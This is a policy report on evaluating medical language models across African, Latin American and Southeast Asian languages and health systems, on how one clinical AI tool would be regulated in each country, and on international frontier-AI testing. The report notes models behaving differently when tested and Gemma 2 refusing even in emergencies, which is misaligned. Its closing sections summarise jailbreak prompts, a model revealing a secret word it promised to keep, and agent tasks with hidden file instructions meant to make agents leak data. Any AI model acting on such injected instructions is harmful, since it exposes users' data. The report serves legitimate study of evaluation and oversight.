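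Countries can adapt HealthBench to their own health systems instead of using the original or writing a completely new test. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapted the criteria to Japanese institutions and care, then marked the same answers against both the adapted criteria and a plain translation of the originals, so any difference in the marks comes from the adaptation. Brazil or Thailand could use the same method to find out how much adaptation matters before paying for a test of its own.

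### Questions from African clinics and medical schools

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,275 questions from 621 contributors at more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. Almost 4,000 are multiple-choice exam questions from experts, and 10,000 are the kind of questions patients ask. Of the 30 models tested on the expert questions, GPT-4o did best with 79%, about nine points below its score on US medical exam questions. Most small models, with under 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored between 40% and 60%.

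The nine-point gap does not show that GPT-4o knew less about African medicine, because the African questions may have been harder. The models also did better on questions that mentioned an African place than on those that didn't. Over 60% of the expert questions came from West Africa, so the test is a weaker guide to how models would perform in Kenya or South Africa. The test is entirely in English, and the models date from 2024.

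For the Rwandan study, Rutunda and colleagues collected questions from the people who would use the tool. Rwanda is a low-income country, but middle-income countries could copy the method.

1. Over three weeks, 101 community health workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda about typical cases.
2. Nurses rejected 1,534 of them as unclear or incomplete, leaving 5,609.
3. Linguists corrected the transcripts and the English translations.
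4. Doctors, senior nurses and five models answered the questions.
5. Six senior doctors rated the answers to a random sample on 11 scales from 1 to 5, including how well each answer understood the local context. The final results cover 506 questions.

On English questions, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. The researchers noticed that the raters seemed to favour the models' long, structured answers over the clinicians' brief ones. The clinicians scored well for leaving out irrelevant material and badly for omitting important information, as expected from busy people dictating short replies. The test was also easier than real use because a fifth of the questions had been removed for being unclear.

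A similar comparison in Kenya had the same result. PATH's *Using human-centered design to shape locally relevant AI in health care* describes how primary care nurses in three counties helped write the cases. Mwaniki and colleagues gave 507 of them to five models and to Kenyan clinicians, and physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 for agreement with guidelines, and the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The clinicians could be expected to get high ratings more than 90% of the time in only two areas, one of which was relevance to the local setting.

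Written cases probably exaggerate the models' advantage, because they leave out the physical examination and because clinicians who treat patients well may write answers with little detail. In the Nairobi trial, GPT-4o's advice improved the clinical notes but did not clearly improve patients' recovery.

### Accuracy from one language to another

In the Rwandan study, the four models that could work in Kinyarwanda scored 0.15 points lower than they did in English, but still outscored the clinicians. The fifth, the medical model Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. The results include only 105 Kinyarwanda questions, which differed from the English ones, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller. Even so, a gap of this size matters much less than the choice of model.

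Machine translation has improved considerably. Linguists had to correct about four-fifths of the 2,784 translations by a Rwandan company's tool. When the team switched to GPT-4o for the remaining 2,825, the linguists left 2,711 (96%) unchanged.

The gaps between languages look wider across many models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested 56 models in 12 languages, and the best scored about 77% overall. Nearly all did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the questions' original language. The gaps among widely used languages such as Portuguese and French were smaller when the questions were first written in Spanish than when they were first written in English. Because language models translated the questions and medical experts checked only samples, some of the gap in Yoruba or Zulu may come from poor translation.

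Southeast Asia is largely missing from that comparison. Indonesian, Thai and Malay are in the team's dataset but not among the 12 languages tested, and Vietnamese is in neither. Vietnam has its own test, *VM14K* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), with 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Vietnamese textbooks, exams and clinical records. In single attempts, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78%, GPT-4o 73% and o3-mini 71%. But on a common English medical test, o3-mini does at least as well as DeepSeek-R1 and much better than GPT-4o. A hospital in Hanoi that chose a model by its English ranking could easily choose one that does worse in Vietnamese.

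The Vietnamese ranking also depends on how researchers score the answers. When Nguyen and colleagues let each model answer three times and took the majority answer, Qwen3-32B rose from 72% to 85% and overtook DeepSeek-R1. Voting rarely helps that much, so the single-attempt score may be low partly because the marking program couldn't read the format of some answers.

In *Beyond English benchmarks*, Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) turned 2,892 published Brazilian case reports into parallel Portuguese and English cases. Four language models were 7.5 to 12.1 percentage points more accurate in English when they had to name the diagnosis. For most of the models, the difference disappeared when they listed possible diagnoses, recommended tests or planned treatment.

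Souza and colleagues conclude that the language gap is limited to retrieving a single answer. Their evidence is weaker for two of the other tasks. The models scored below 0.10 out of 1 for recommending tests and 0.20 to 0.27 for listing possible diagnoses, and with scores this low, a real difference between languages could easily go unnoticed.

The models also did better on diseases endemic to Brazil than on the average case, which the paper takes as evidence that they saw enough tropical medicine in training. But tuberculosis makes up 71 of the 219 cases in the tropical group, and English medical literature covers it thoroughly. The result is weaker evidence of how well the models handle Chagas disease, which had 21 cases.

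### Whether answers follow national guidelines

Brazil's health ministry publishes official treatment guidelines that managers in the public health system must follow. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, used all 178 of them to build two tests in Portuguese. One has 1,780 true or false statements, half of them altered in a single detail, such as a dose. The other has 890 open questions. (The first is called HealthBench-BR, but it is not an adaptation of OpenAI's test.)

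| Model | True or false | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, with more reasoning | 79% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 70% |
| Google's AI summaries in search | 71% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model | 59% | 28% |
| The same small model, trained on the guidelines | 84% | 85% |
| The same small model, untrained but able to search the guidelines | 88% | 87% |

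The scores are for the half of the guidelines that the team set aside for testing. Random guessing would score 50% on the true or false statements, so 79% is less impressive than it looks. Gemini also called 63% of the statements true when only half were, which suggests it would be more likely to accept a wrong dose than to reject a correct one.

The last row is the most useful for a health ministry. A small, fairly old model that could look up the guidelines beat much larger models that answered from memory. Other countries could copy this cheaply, since it requires a set of digital guidelines and a search tool. The advantage would probably be smaller in a real clinic, because the team wrote the questions directly from the guidelines and patients' problems rarely match a guideline neatly. The large models might do much better if they could look up the same guidelines. Companies have since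 released stronger models, but those models' scores on these tests do not seem to be public.

Kenya has the beginnings of a similar test. For *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) had a model write thousands of questions in English and Swahili from the national guidelines. Kenyan physicians then refined the questions. The Kenya Medical Association took part.

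Advice can follow guidelines and still be unsafe for a particular patient, for example when a model recommends the approved treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have. In the AI Consult review, 99% of the advice on managing patients agreed with local guidelines, but physicians still found harmful recommendations.

International guideline tests will not fill this gap soon. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) covers 3,418 guideline documents but lists no national sources from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

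### Refusals and dangerous answers in Hausa

Most multilingual safety research measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. *AfriGuard* (2026) extends this testing to African languages, with prompts set in countries where people speak them. But a mother who asks how to treat a feverish child should get an answer, and refusal tests cannot measure whether that answer is correct.

In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) measured whether language models' answers were medically correct in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in matching English and Hausa versions. In one, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment, which would risk drug resistance. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against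 Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

Five small models that can run on a clinic's own computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The models failed in different ways:

- Gemma 2 often refused to answer, even in emergencies.
- Llama 3.1 sometimes replied in Swahili, an unrelated language.
- MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, usually timed out.

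Gabriel and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the small models as harmful on average in Hausa. A score of 0 means a wrong, missing or unintelligible answer, and the second rater's average was slightly positive (0.18). It would be fairer to call the models useless on average and sometimes dangerous. In Hausa, 38% of answers were harmful if garbled replies count as harm and 25% if they don't, compared with 5% in English.

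The paper's other main conclusion is that Hausa itself is not the obstacle, because a frontier model from Google scored 1.75 in it. This conclusion rests on very few answers. The five small models gave 120 of the 128 answers, which leaves eight for the frontier model, and the published averages for each disease add up only if all eight were about tuberculosis. Four correct or nearly correct answers about one disease are encouraging, but they do not establish that the model is safe for a Hausa speaker with malaria.

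Clinics with unreliable internet have good reason to prefer a small model that runs locally, although small models did worst in Hausa. Kenya's draft rule on storing data in the country gives clinics there another reason to choose one.

### Language in the rules

Vietnam's AI law prioritizes local languages in the models the state wants to build, but this goal for developers is not a condition for using a medical tool.

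Regulators could still read broader wording as requiring tests in the local language. South Africa's question about performance on local populations could cover language, because Zulu speakers and English speakers are different populations for a chatbot, even at the same clinic. Under Mexico's guideline, representative data for a high-risk system would have to include Nahuatl or Maya speakers in some clinics. Neither passage mentions language, so a company could argue that an English test is enough.

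Gabriel and colleagues propose a more explicit rule for buyers. Under this rule, clinics should not rely on models below the frontier for clinical guidance in languages "in which they have not been evaluated". The rule is sensible, but four Hausa answers do little to justify exempting frontier models. A simpler version would apply to every model and name the languages that matter for the tool's purpose. AI Consult reads notes that clinical officers type largely in English shorthand, so it most needs a test on those notes. An app that answers patients in Mombasa needs a test in Swahili.

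### Local tests and shared ones

Building a local test is affordable for a health ministry. At the rates in the Rwandan study, vetting the questions, correcting the transcripts and translations, and paying clinicians for model answers would cost roughly $30,000 to $40,000. That excludes staff, software, phones and training. Expert marking, at $9.17 per question and answer, is the larger long-term expense. If each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, checking all the answers would cost over $13 million a year even at a tenth of that rate. A ministry would have to check a sample, or have a second model mark the answers and physicians check its marking.

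A small test set can be enough to reject a poor model, but not to rank two good ones. With 500 questions and a score of about 80%, the margin of error is roughly 3.5 percentage points either way.

Published test questions become less useful for evaluating models that have trained on them. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, audited 56 medical tests and found widespread risks of such leakage. Olatunji and colleagues recommend AfriMed-QA for both training and testing models. Training on it could improve a model, but the developer could then no longer use the same questions as evidence of how well the model performs. Souza and colleagues looked for leakage by comparing accuracy across the years in which the Brazilian cases appeared, and found no trend. This check cannot rule out leakage, because models that had seen cases from every year would also show no trend.

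Nguyen and colleagues keep 2,000 Vietnamese questions private for their leaderboard. Rwanda went further and published only the 524 questions sampled for expert rating. The Rwanda Biomedical Centre, part of the health ministry's system, holds the full set and will share it with researchers who offer "fair value exchange", so that the people who produced the data benefit from its use. Even a private set can leak, because testing a model on a foreign company's servers means sending the company the questions. A ministry would need a contract that forbids the company to keep them.

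A ministry that owns its test questions still needs money to run them. The Gates Foundation funded both the Rwandan and the Kenyan comparisons under the same grant, and if its priorities change, a ministry could be left without money to test the next model. Shared tests spread the cost and suit knowledge that is the same everywhere, such as the signs of a stroke. National guidelines, local drug names and the staff's own shorthand need a local set of questions, which the ministry would have to update whenever it changes a guideline.

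## How one clinical tool would be classed in each country

The legal duties that come with a language model depend on how each country classes the product, so a clinic can't infer them from a good score on a local test. The same tool can be in the lowest risk tier of Vietnam's AI law and the highest device class in Brazil.

Suppose a company sells a tool much like AI Consult, which Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi use. The tool works inside the patient record. When a clinician enters a diagnosis or treatment plan, it sends the notes to another company's general-purpose language model and displays a comment with a short reason. The clinician can follow the comment or ignore it. Clinical officers and nurses use the tool, and no physician reads the comments. Their patients have anything from a cold to suspected meningitis. The company declares that the tool gives advice on diagnosis and treatment,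 so it can't claim to be selling a general assistant.

No regulator seems to have published a decision on a product exactly like this, so the classes below come from applying the texts as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rules | What decides the class | Class | Evidence, and who checks it before use | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU device law and AI Act | Advice on diagnosis or treatment | IIa to III; high-risk | Clinical evaluation and technical file; a notified body | Device law yes; AI Act duties from August 2028 |
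| Vietnam, AI law | Whether the tool is on the list | Low-risk | None; the provider classes it | Yes |
| Vietnam, device rules | Energy delivered, vital functions monitored | Probably A or B | Declaration of standards; no prior review | Yes |
| Brazil, ANVISA | Harm that a wrong decision could cause | Probably IV | Clinical evaluation and validation; ANVISA | Yes |
| Brazil, medical council | Whether a responsible physician can step in | Medium with one, probably high without | Risk assessment; the institution itself | Yes |
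| South Africa | Influence on clinical decisions | Probably C or D | Technical file and foreign approval; SAHPRA compares documents | Guidance in use; no product registration |
| Kenya, AI bill | Use in health care | High-risk, once regulations exist | Risk and human rights assessments; the provider or clinic | No |
| Kenya, device guideline | Purpose, importance of the information, severity of the condition | Perhaps B or C | Validation and clinical evidence; the Pharmacy and Poisons Board | Unclear |
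| Peru, AI regulation | Guidance on diagnosis or treatment | High-risk | Register or impact analysis; the clinic | Yes, in stages |
| Mexico, health ministry guideline | Severity, and whether the clinician can review the reasons | Moderate, or high for critical illness | Validation on Mexican patients if high; COFEPRIS for registration | Disputable |

### The words that decide

In the EU, the tool is a medical device because it informs decisions about diagnosis and treatment. It is at least class IIa, and on a literal reading it is class III, since a wrong decision about meningitis can kill. In either class it is high-risk under the AI Act, because a notified body has to check it.

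The tool is not on Vietnam's high-risk list, because both health entries require a robot. It doesn't fit the medium tier either, because that tier is for systems that could mislead people about whether they are dealing with a machine, and the clinicians know that a machine wrote the comments. The ministry could still order the tool to be reclassified under the law's general definition of high-risk, since bad advice on meningitis could significantly damage a patient's health.

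On a plain reading of Brazil's rules, the tool is in class IV. Rule 11 in the English translation of Resolution 751, Anvisa's *Resolution* (2022), puts software that supports diagnostic or treatment decisions in class II, but raises it to class III if those decisions could cause serious deterioration and to class IV if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The company can't lower the class by pointing to the clinician, because the rule is written on the assumption that a person makes the decision. It could reach class II only by limiting the tool to minor illnesses.

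ANVISA would then examine the clinical evaluation, validation and risk management before registering the tool for ten years. The English text of ANVISA's Resolution 657, *Collegiate Board Resolution* (2022), also requires a design that ensures "repeatability, reliability, and performance". A language model that answers the same question differently each time may not meet the repeatability requirement. The text has no clause on AI or training data, so the duty to justify training databases that Oliveira and colleagues describe presumably comes from another rule or from ANVISA's practice. ANVISA told a hearing at the Câmara dos Deputados that a revision of the resolution would add mechanisms for new AI technologies.

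Brazil's medical council makes the tool's risk level depend on a supervising physician. Annex II of its rules, Conselho Federal de Medicina's *Resolução CFM N° 2.454* (2026), puts a tool in the medium level if a "profissional" (professional) can catch its errors before they do harm. It then presumes that the "médico responsável" (responsible physician) will intervene. A nurse could meet the first condition but not the second. If no physician reviews the plans, there is no basis for that presumption, and the high level is the better reading. Article 18 would be a bigger problem for the clinic than the risk level, because it reserves every decision on diagnosis and prescription for physicians.

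South Africa would probably ask for a foreign approval, although a company could read its classification rules as not requiring one. SAHPRA's AI communication would probably put the tool in class C or D, which both need a foreign approval, because it influences clinical decisions. But in the same communication, SAHPRA tells companies to work out the class from its *Guideline for Classification of Medical Devices and IVDs* (2025), which has no rule for software that gives advice. The guideline puts powered diagnostic devices in class A, with examination lights and hospital beds, unless a specific rule covers them. The nearest rule, for class B, covers devices such as electrocardiographs. A company that followed the guideline could therefore put the tool in class A and conclude that it needs no foreign approval. SAHPRA has the final decision and would presumably follow its newer AI communication.

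The company may have no foreign approval to show, because it is hard to document another company's language model. A Brazilian class III or IV registration would count as foreign approval. A class II notification probably would not, because SAHPRA asks for "pre-market approval or registration" and ANVISA does not technically analyze notifications.

Kenya's bill, which is not yet binding, would probably class the tool as high-risk, but only after a minister writes the necessary regulations. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, a clause-by-clause commentary by the law firm Oraro & Company Advocates, reproduces a definition of high-risk systems that ends "as prescribed by regulations". The minister could hardly leave out a tool that comments on treatment, since clause 25 names health care. The duties in clause 26 include accuracy, which the Parliament of Kenya's digest omits.

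For now, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board's guideline matters more in Kenya, if it is in force. The Board once placed AI Consult outside its remit, but it would find that hard to do again because, according to Ngugi, the guideline covers AI systems that help clinicians make medical decisions. On the international forum's grid, a comment that leads a clinician to change a treatment "drives" management, which means category II for a serious condition and III for a critical one. The tool's class in Kenya is a guess, but it would be B or C if the Board matches these categories to its middle classes. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) Regulation Compared*, software in classes B to D has to pass an evaluation, which an EU, US, Canadian, Australian or Japanese approval can shorten.

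Peru's regulation is the easiest to apply. It classes guidance on diagnosis or treatment as high-risk if it can significantly affect wellbeing, and it has no exemption for tools that only assist a clinician.

In Mexico, the tool is moderate-risk for serious illness and high-risk for critical illness, as long as the clinician can review the reason behind each comment. It is debatable whether a nurse with a queue of patients can do this. If not, the tool counts as "determining" the decision and is high-risk for serious illness too.

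### High-risk does not mean the same check

The tool is high-risk in the EU and Peru, and would be under Kenya's bill. In the EU, an outside body examines the company's evidence before the tool is sold. In Peru, the clinic does its own paperwork, and under Kenya's bill the provider or clinic would assess the risks itself. Comparing countries by risk tier alone would miss this difference between Peru and the EU.

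Brazil has no AI law in force, but ANVISA would review the clinical evidence before any clinic bought the tool. That review would probably help a patient more than a high-risk label that nobody checks. South Africa's checks fall between the two, since SAHPRA can ask for local evidence but for now mostly compares documents.

None of the texts clearly requires a randomised trial like the one in Nairobi. South Africa comes closest to requiring the right evidence, because SAHPRA asks for performance figures from realistic conditions that show how people and the software work together. A company could meet that requirement with a much smaller study. A test of the model alone would have missed that officers in Nairobi often didn't use good advice.

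### Changing one fact at a time

| Rules | The tool answers patients directly | The tool acts without confirmation | The company replaces the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Still high-risk; patients must know it is AI | Still high-risk | May end the grace period for tools already on sale |
| Vietnam, AI law | Usually medium-risk | Still not on the list | No new check unless the risk rises |
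| Brazil, ANVISA | Same class; menus must be in Portuguese | Same class | Change petition |
| Brazil, medical council | Doctors may not leave diagnoses to it | High, and in conflict with Article 18 | New check against ethics and patients' rights |
| South Africa | Same class | Probably closer to D | Notice to SAHPRA, probably a review |
| Kenya, AI bill | Still high-risk | Still high-risk; human oversight required for critical decisions | No repeat assessment; yearly reports |
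| Kenya, device guideline | Probably a higher class | Probably a higher class | Version records and a way back to the old model |
| Peru | Still high-risk | Possibly prohibited | Private clinics update their register |
| Mexico | Conflicts with the rule that staff check outputs | High | Must match any foreign approval used |

If the tool answers patients, Vietnam would usually move it up to medium risk, which adds paperwork but does not require a test before use to check that its advice is right.

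In Brazil, ANVISA classes software by the harm a bad decision could cause. A patient's bad decision can be as harmful as a nurse's, so the class stays the same when patients use the tool instead of nurses. ANVISA allows menus in English or Spanish only for software that is not meant for laypeople, so the company would have to translate them into Portuguese. The rule does not cover the model's answers, which are harder to get right in Portuguese. The medical council puts chatbots in its low level only if they give general information without personalised clinical advice, so this one would not qualify, because it would comment on the patient's own symptoms.

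If the tool changes a prescription on its own, Vietnam's list still does not cover it, because no robot is involved. Most people would call this version dangerous. Vietnam's rules on medical practice would be an obstacle, though, since they reserve prescribing for licensed practitioners.

Brazil's medical council handles this case better because its annex allows a medium-risk tool to move to the high level if it gains autonomy or if a hospital uses it in a more sensitive setting. In Peru, the tool might be illegal if the Secretariat read the ban on "autonomous lethal capacity" as covering more than weapons. Mexico accepts software that acts alone only for a very narrow purpose, and a tool that covers every diagnosis in primary care is too broad.

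If the company replaces the language model with a newer one and leaves the screens unchanged, the risk class stays the same almost everywhere, because it depends on how much harm an error could do, not how often the model makes one. Brazil's medical council lets very robust tools move from medium to low risk, but only if they are then used where little is at stake.

Any protection therefore comes from separate rules on changes, and ANVISA's are the clearest. Resolution 657 requires a petition for any change that may significantly affect clinical functions, safety or effectiveness, but exempts simple maintenance such as bug fixes. A new language model would need a petition. Resolution 751 separates changes that ANVISA must approve first from those that a company can make once it has filed. If ANVISA required approval first, clinics would have to keep using the old model until then, and its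 supplier might withdraw it before ANVISA had finished.

A company that rents a model over the internet can follow SAHPRA's advice to lock the version only if its supplier keeps the old version running and doesn't change it without notice. A new model may also no longer match the foreign approval.

In the EU, replacing the tool's underlying model probably counts as a significant design change, which would end the AI Act's grace period for a tool already on sale. This gives the company a reason to keep an old and possibly worse model. Vietnam's AI law, by contrast, requires a new assessment after significant changes only for high-risk systems, so a company could replace the model in a lower-risk tool every month without telling the AI regulator.

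The tool's written instructions can matter as much as the model. Penda edited them to relax its threshold for red alerts, which changed how often officers got a serious warning. SAHPRA gives an adjusted decision threshold as an example of what a change plan should cover. ANVISA's wording is broad enough to include such an adjustment, but a company could easily regard an edit to the instructions as maintenance. Regulators would do well to name such edits explicitly.

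### What explains the differences

Some of the widest gaps in classification are within a single country. In Brazil, ANVISA would probably put the tool in its top class, while the medical council would rate it medium risk if a physician supervised. In South Africa, one SAHPRA document points to class A and another to class C or D. The two texts in each pair apply to the same national industry, and SAHPRA's two documents come from the same staff, so national ambitions and capacity can't be the main explanation for these gaps.

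In Brazil, the likelier reason is that different bodies wrote the rules. ANVISA regulates products, and its rule depends on the harm a decision could cause. The council represents doctors, and its medium level depends on a doctor stepping in. The wording of the rules supports this explanation, but no record of the council's discussions confirms it.

In South Africa, the age of the borrowed rules matters more. SAHPRA's classification rules date from 2016, before the agency existed, and sort devices mainly by contact with the body and by energy. Its AI communication dates from 2025 and draws on newer international documents about software. Brazil also had older device rules until 2022, when ANVISA replaced them with rules close to Europe's current ones and gave companies 365 days to apply for registration of products that had moved to a higher class. Two countries that say they follow international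 device rules can put the same software at opposite ends of the scale because they copied those rules at different times.

Kenya's bill takes its tiers from Europe, but its drafters almost certainly also reused text from the country's data protection law. Clause 22, on the budget of the AI Commissioner's office, provides for reserves that "the Data Commissioner" may consider necessary. This reuse may also explain why the bill relies on impact assessments, a public register and complaints, as privacy law does, and includes no check by an outside body before a product goes on sale. That wider influence is a guess, because the reference to the Data Commissioner is evidence only that the drafters copied the budget clause.

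Limited regulatory capacity explains fairly well why South Africa requires a foreign approval, since SAHPRA says in the AI communication that it is still building that capacity. It explains Vietnam's approach less well, because Vietnam's health ministry already reviews evidence for riskier devices and the country's early draft of the high-risk list would have covered this tool.

The wish to build a national industry is the hardest explanation to test. Kenya's bill would give sandbox priority to products that address national needs, and Brazil's medical council lists free enterprise and economic development among its principles, but neither provision changes the tool's class. The wish for hospitals to adopt AI may explain Vietnam's short list, though no published drafting record shows this. The most direct evidence of industry influence is from Mexico, where the device makers' association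 says the industry asked for health AI to go through COFEPRIS. That affected which body decides the tool's class but not the class itself.

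## Middle-income countries and the oversight of frontier AI

The rules that would classify a tool like AI Consult apply to the finished product and its users. The language model inside comes from another company, usually in the United States or China, which sells the same model for writing computer code, letters and school essays. A health regulator in Pretoria or Nairobi can question the maker of the medical product, but that maker often knows little about how the model was trained or when it will change. Other institutions oversee the models, and middle-income countries have a much smaller role in them than in health regulation.

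### Clinical harm and the dangers of frontier models

A clinical tool does harm when somebody acts on its bad advice. Oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is mostly about two other dangers. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, for example to break into computer systems or develop a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it.

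Health researchers can count clinical harm, as they did in the Nairobi trial, but nobody can run such a trial for a disaster that has never happened and would be intolerable even once. Clinical results also come from patients who do not try to make their X-rays fool the software, whereas criminals reword refused requests and a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test. Good results in clinics are therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe from misuse or under control.

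Frontier regulators can still learn about human oversight from clinics. At Penda, clinical officers caught fewer than half of the tool's harmful recommendations, even though they knew their own patients and the tool was not trying to deceive anyone. A person who has to approve hundreds of actions by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, would probably do worse.

Clinical and frontier risks overlap most clearly in language. If a model refuses to help with a fraud in English but agrees in Swahili, a criminal in London can use that weakness as easily as one in Nairobi, because translation is nearly free. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to want good safety tests in Swahili. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test in which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, received 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave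 no unsafe answers in English, five in Tagalog and eight in Swahili. A program translated the requests and a small AI model labelled the answers, so mistakes in either step may account for part of the gap.

### Who has a seat

| Body | What it does | Part played by middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Network of government testing institutes | Joint tests and guidance on methods | Kenya is a member |
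| UN scientific panel on AI | Yearly summary of the evidence | Individual experts from every region |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion among governments | Open to every UN member |
| AI summits | Voluntary declarations and promises | India was the host in 2026 |

Only the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tests models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in late 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British member, the AI Security Institute, reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document on best practice.

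Kenya is the only middle-income member of the International AI Safety Network, so Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Vietnam have no say in how the network tests models. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* quotes Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, who hoped at the launch that the network would "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation".

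The UN's bodies are open to many more countries but work less directly with AI models. A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can inspect a model or order a company to do anything. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and summarise research without recommending particular policies. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The resolution set the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

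After earlier AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, India hosted the first in a middle-income country, in New Delhi in February 2026. Several leading AI companies promised there to improve their testing across languages and local uses, which is close to what clinics in Mombasa or Hanoi need. However, the promise is voluntary, and India is not in the testing network. Agreement among the largest powers may also be getting harder, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests.

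Some governments deal with AI companies directly. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya signed a declaration in September 2026 with Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, to cooperate on responsible AI, research and applications. The signing came days after Anthropic had named Kenya in a report on threats. Singapore followed on 14 October. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that the company promised technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models. Such deals can give a small country more contact with a developer than a UN meeting would, but they depend on the company's goodwill.

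### The joint tests across languages

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered chat models and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents.

| | Chat test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and leaks of sensitive information; the UK for cybersecurity |
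| Models tested | Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One large closed model and one smaller open model |
| Languages | Ten, including Kiswahili and Malay | Nine, including Kiswahili and Hindi, for fraud and leaks |
| Size | 699 prompts in English, translated in full or in part | 158 tasks on fraud and leaks |
| Kenya's part | Checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated, checked answers, helped analyse the cybersecurity results |

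*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the chat test, which used prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). Singapore ran the prompts in every language. A third model then judged whether each answer was safe and relevant, and people who knew the language checked its verdicts and overruled it where they disagreed.

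People accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's, averaged across languages. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Results on jailbreaks were weaker in some languages. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them safely. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category, so the choice of model mattered more than the usual gap between languages.

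The Kenyan team's notes are more useful than the averages. One answer gave some of the steps of an illegal act before stating that the act was illegal. Another contained a promise not to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Several Kiswahili questions received answers in English. The AI judge also made mistakes, such as recording "no refusal" for an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). A medical chatbot that opens with a warning and then gives a dangerous dose would fail in the same way as the secret-word answer, and an automatic check might well miss the error.

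Canada's team found a different problem with the prompts, one of which was meant to catch models that help people copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer would not break the law there. This example of local validation in a legal setting suggests that translation alone does not make a shared test fit each country.

Vij and colleagues present the exercise as the start of a common approach to testing frontier models. But neither of the two models they tested was at the frontier, and the team ran most prompts only once, with few people checking each language. The results are weak evidence about the models that companies sell today, though the method should be more useful.

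The agent test examined what a model does when it can use tools such as email or a banking app. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the tools only simulated their effects, so no agent could send real money. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the user made an ordinary request, but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data. An agent that refused an ordinary request failed, because the test did not count a useless agent as safe. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation.

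This part of the work is relevant to hospitals because the same kind of hidden instruction could make an agent that sorts patients' messages leak their records. None of the tasks tested medical advice, so a health ministry could use the network's results to assess the risk of data leaks, but not whether an agent recommends the right dose.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* traces who did what in the three tests. The leading institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya went from checking answers to writing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model in any test. Of the non-leading institutes with a substantial part in designing the agent test, only Kenya's did not run models. National income cannot fully explain this, because there is no record of Canada running a model either. The documents don't show whether the two countries chose this role or had no alternative.

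The paper also notes that the AI judges in the agent test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the languages of participants with little or no control over the tools. The chat test does not fit this pattern. Its judge and the human checkers disagreed most often in Japanese (19% of cases), although Japan had run some of the tests itself, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages where they disagreed in more than 5% of cases. The judges' errors probably depend on the task and the judge as much as on who controls the tools, and each language needs its own human check either way.

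### Decisions that other governments make

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a model's maker, evaluate the model directly or through outside experts, and order the maker to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

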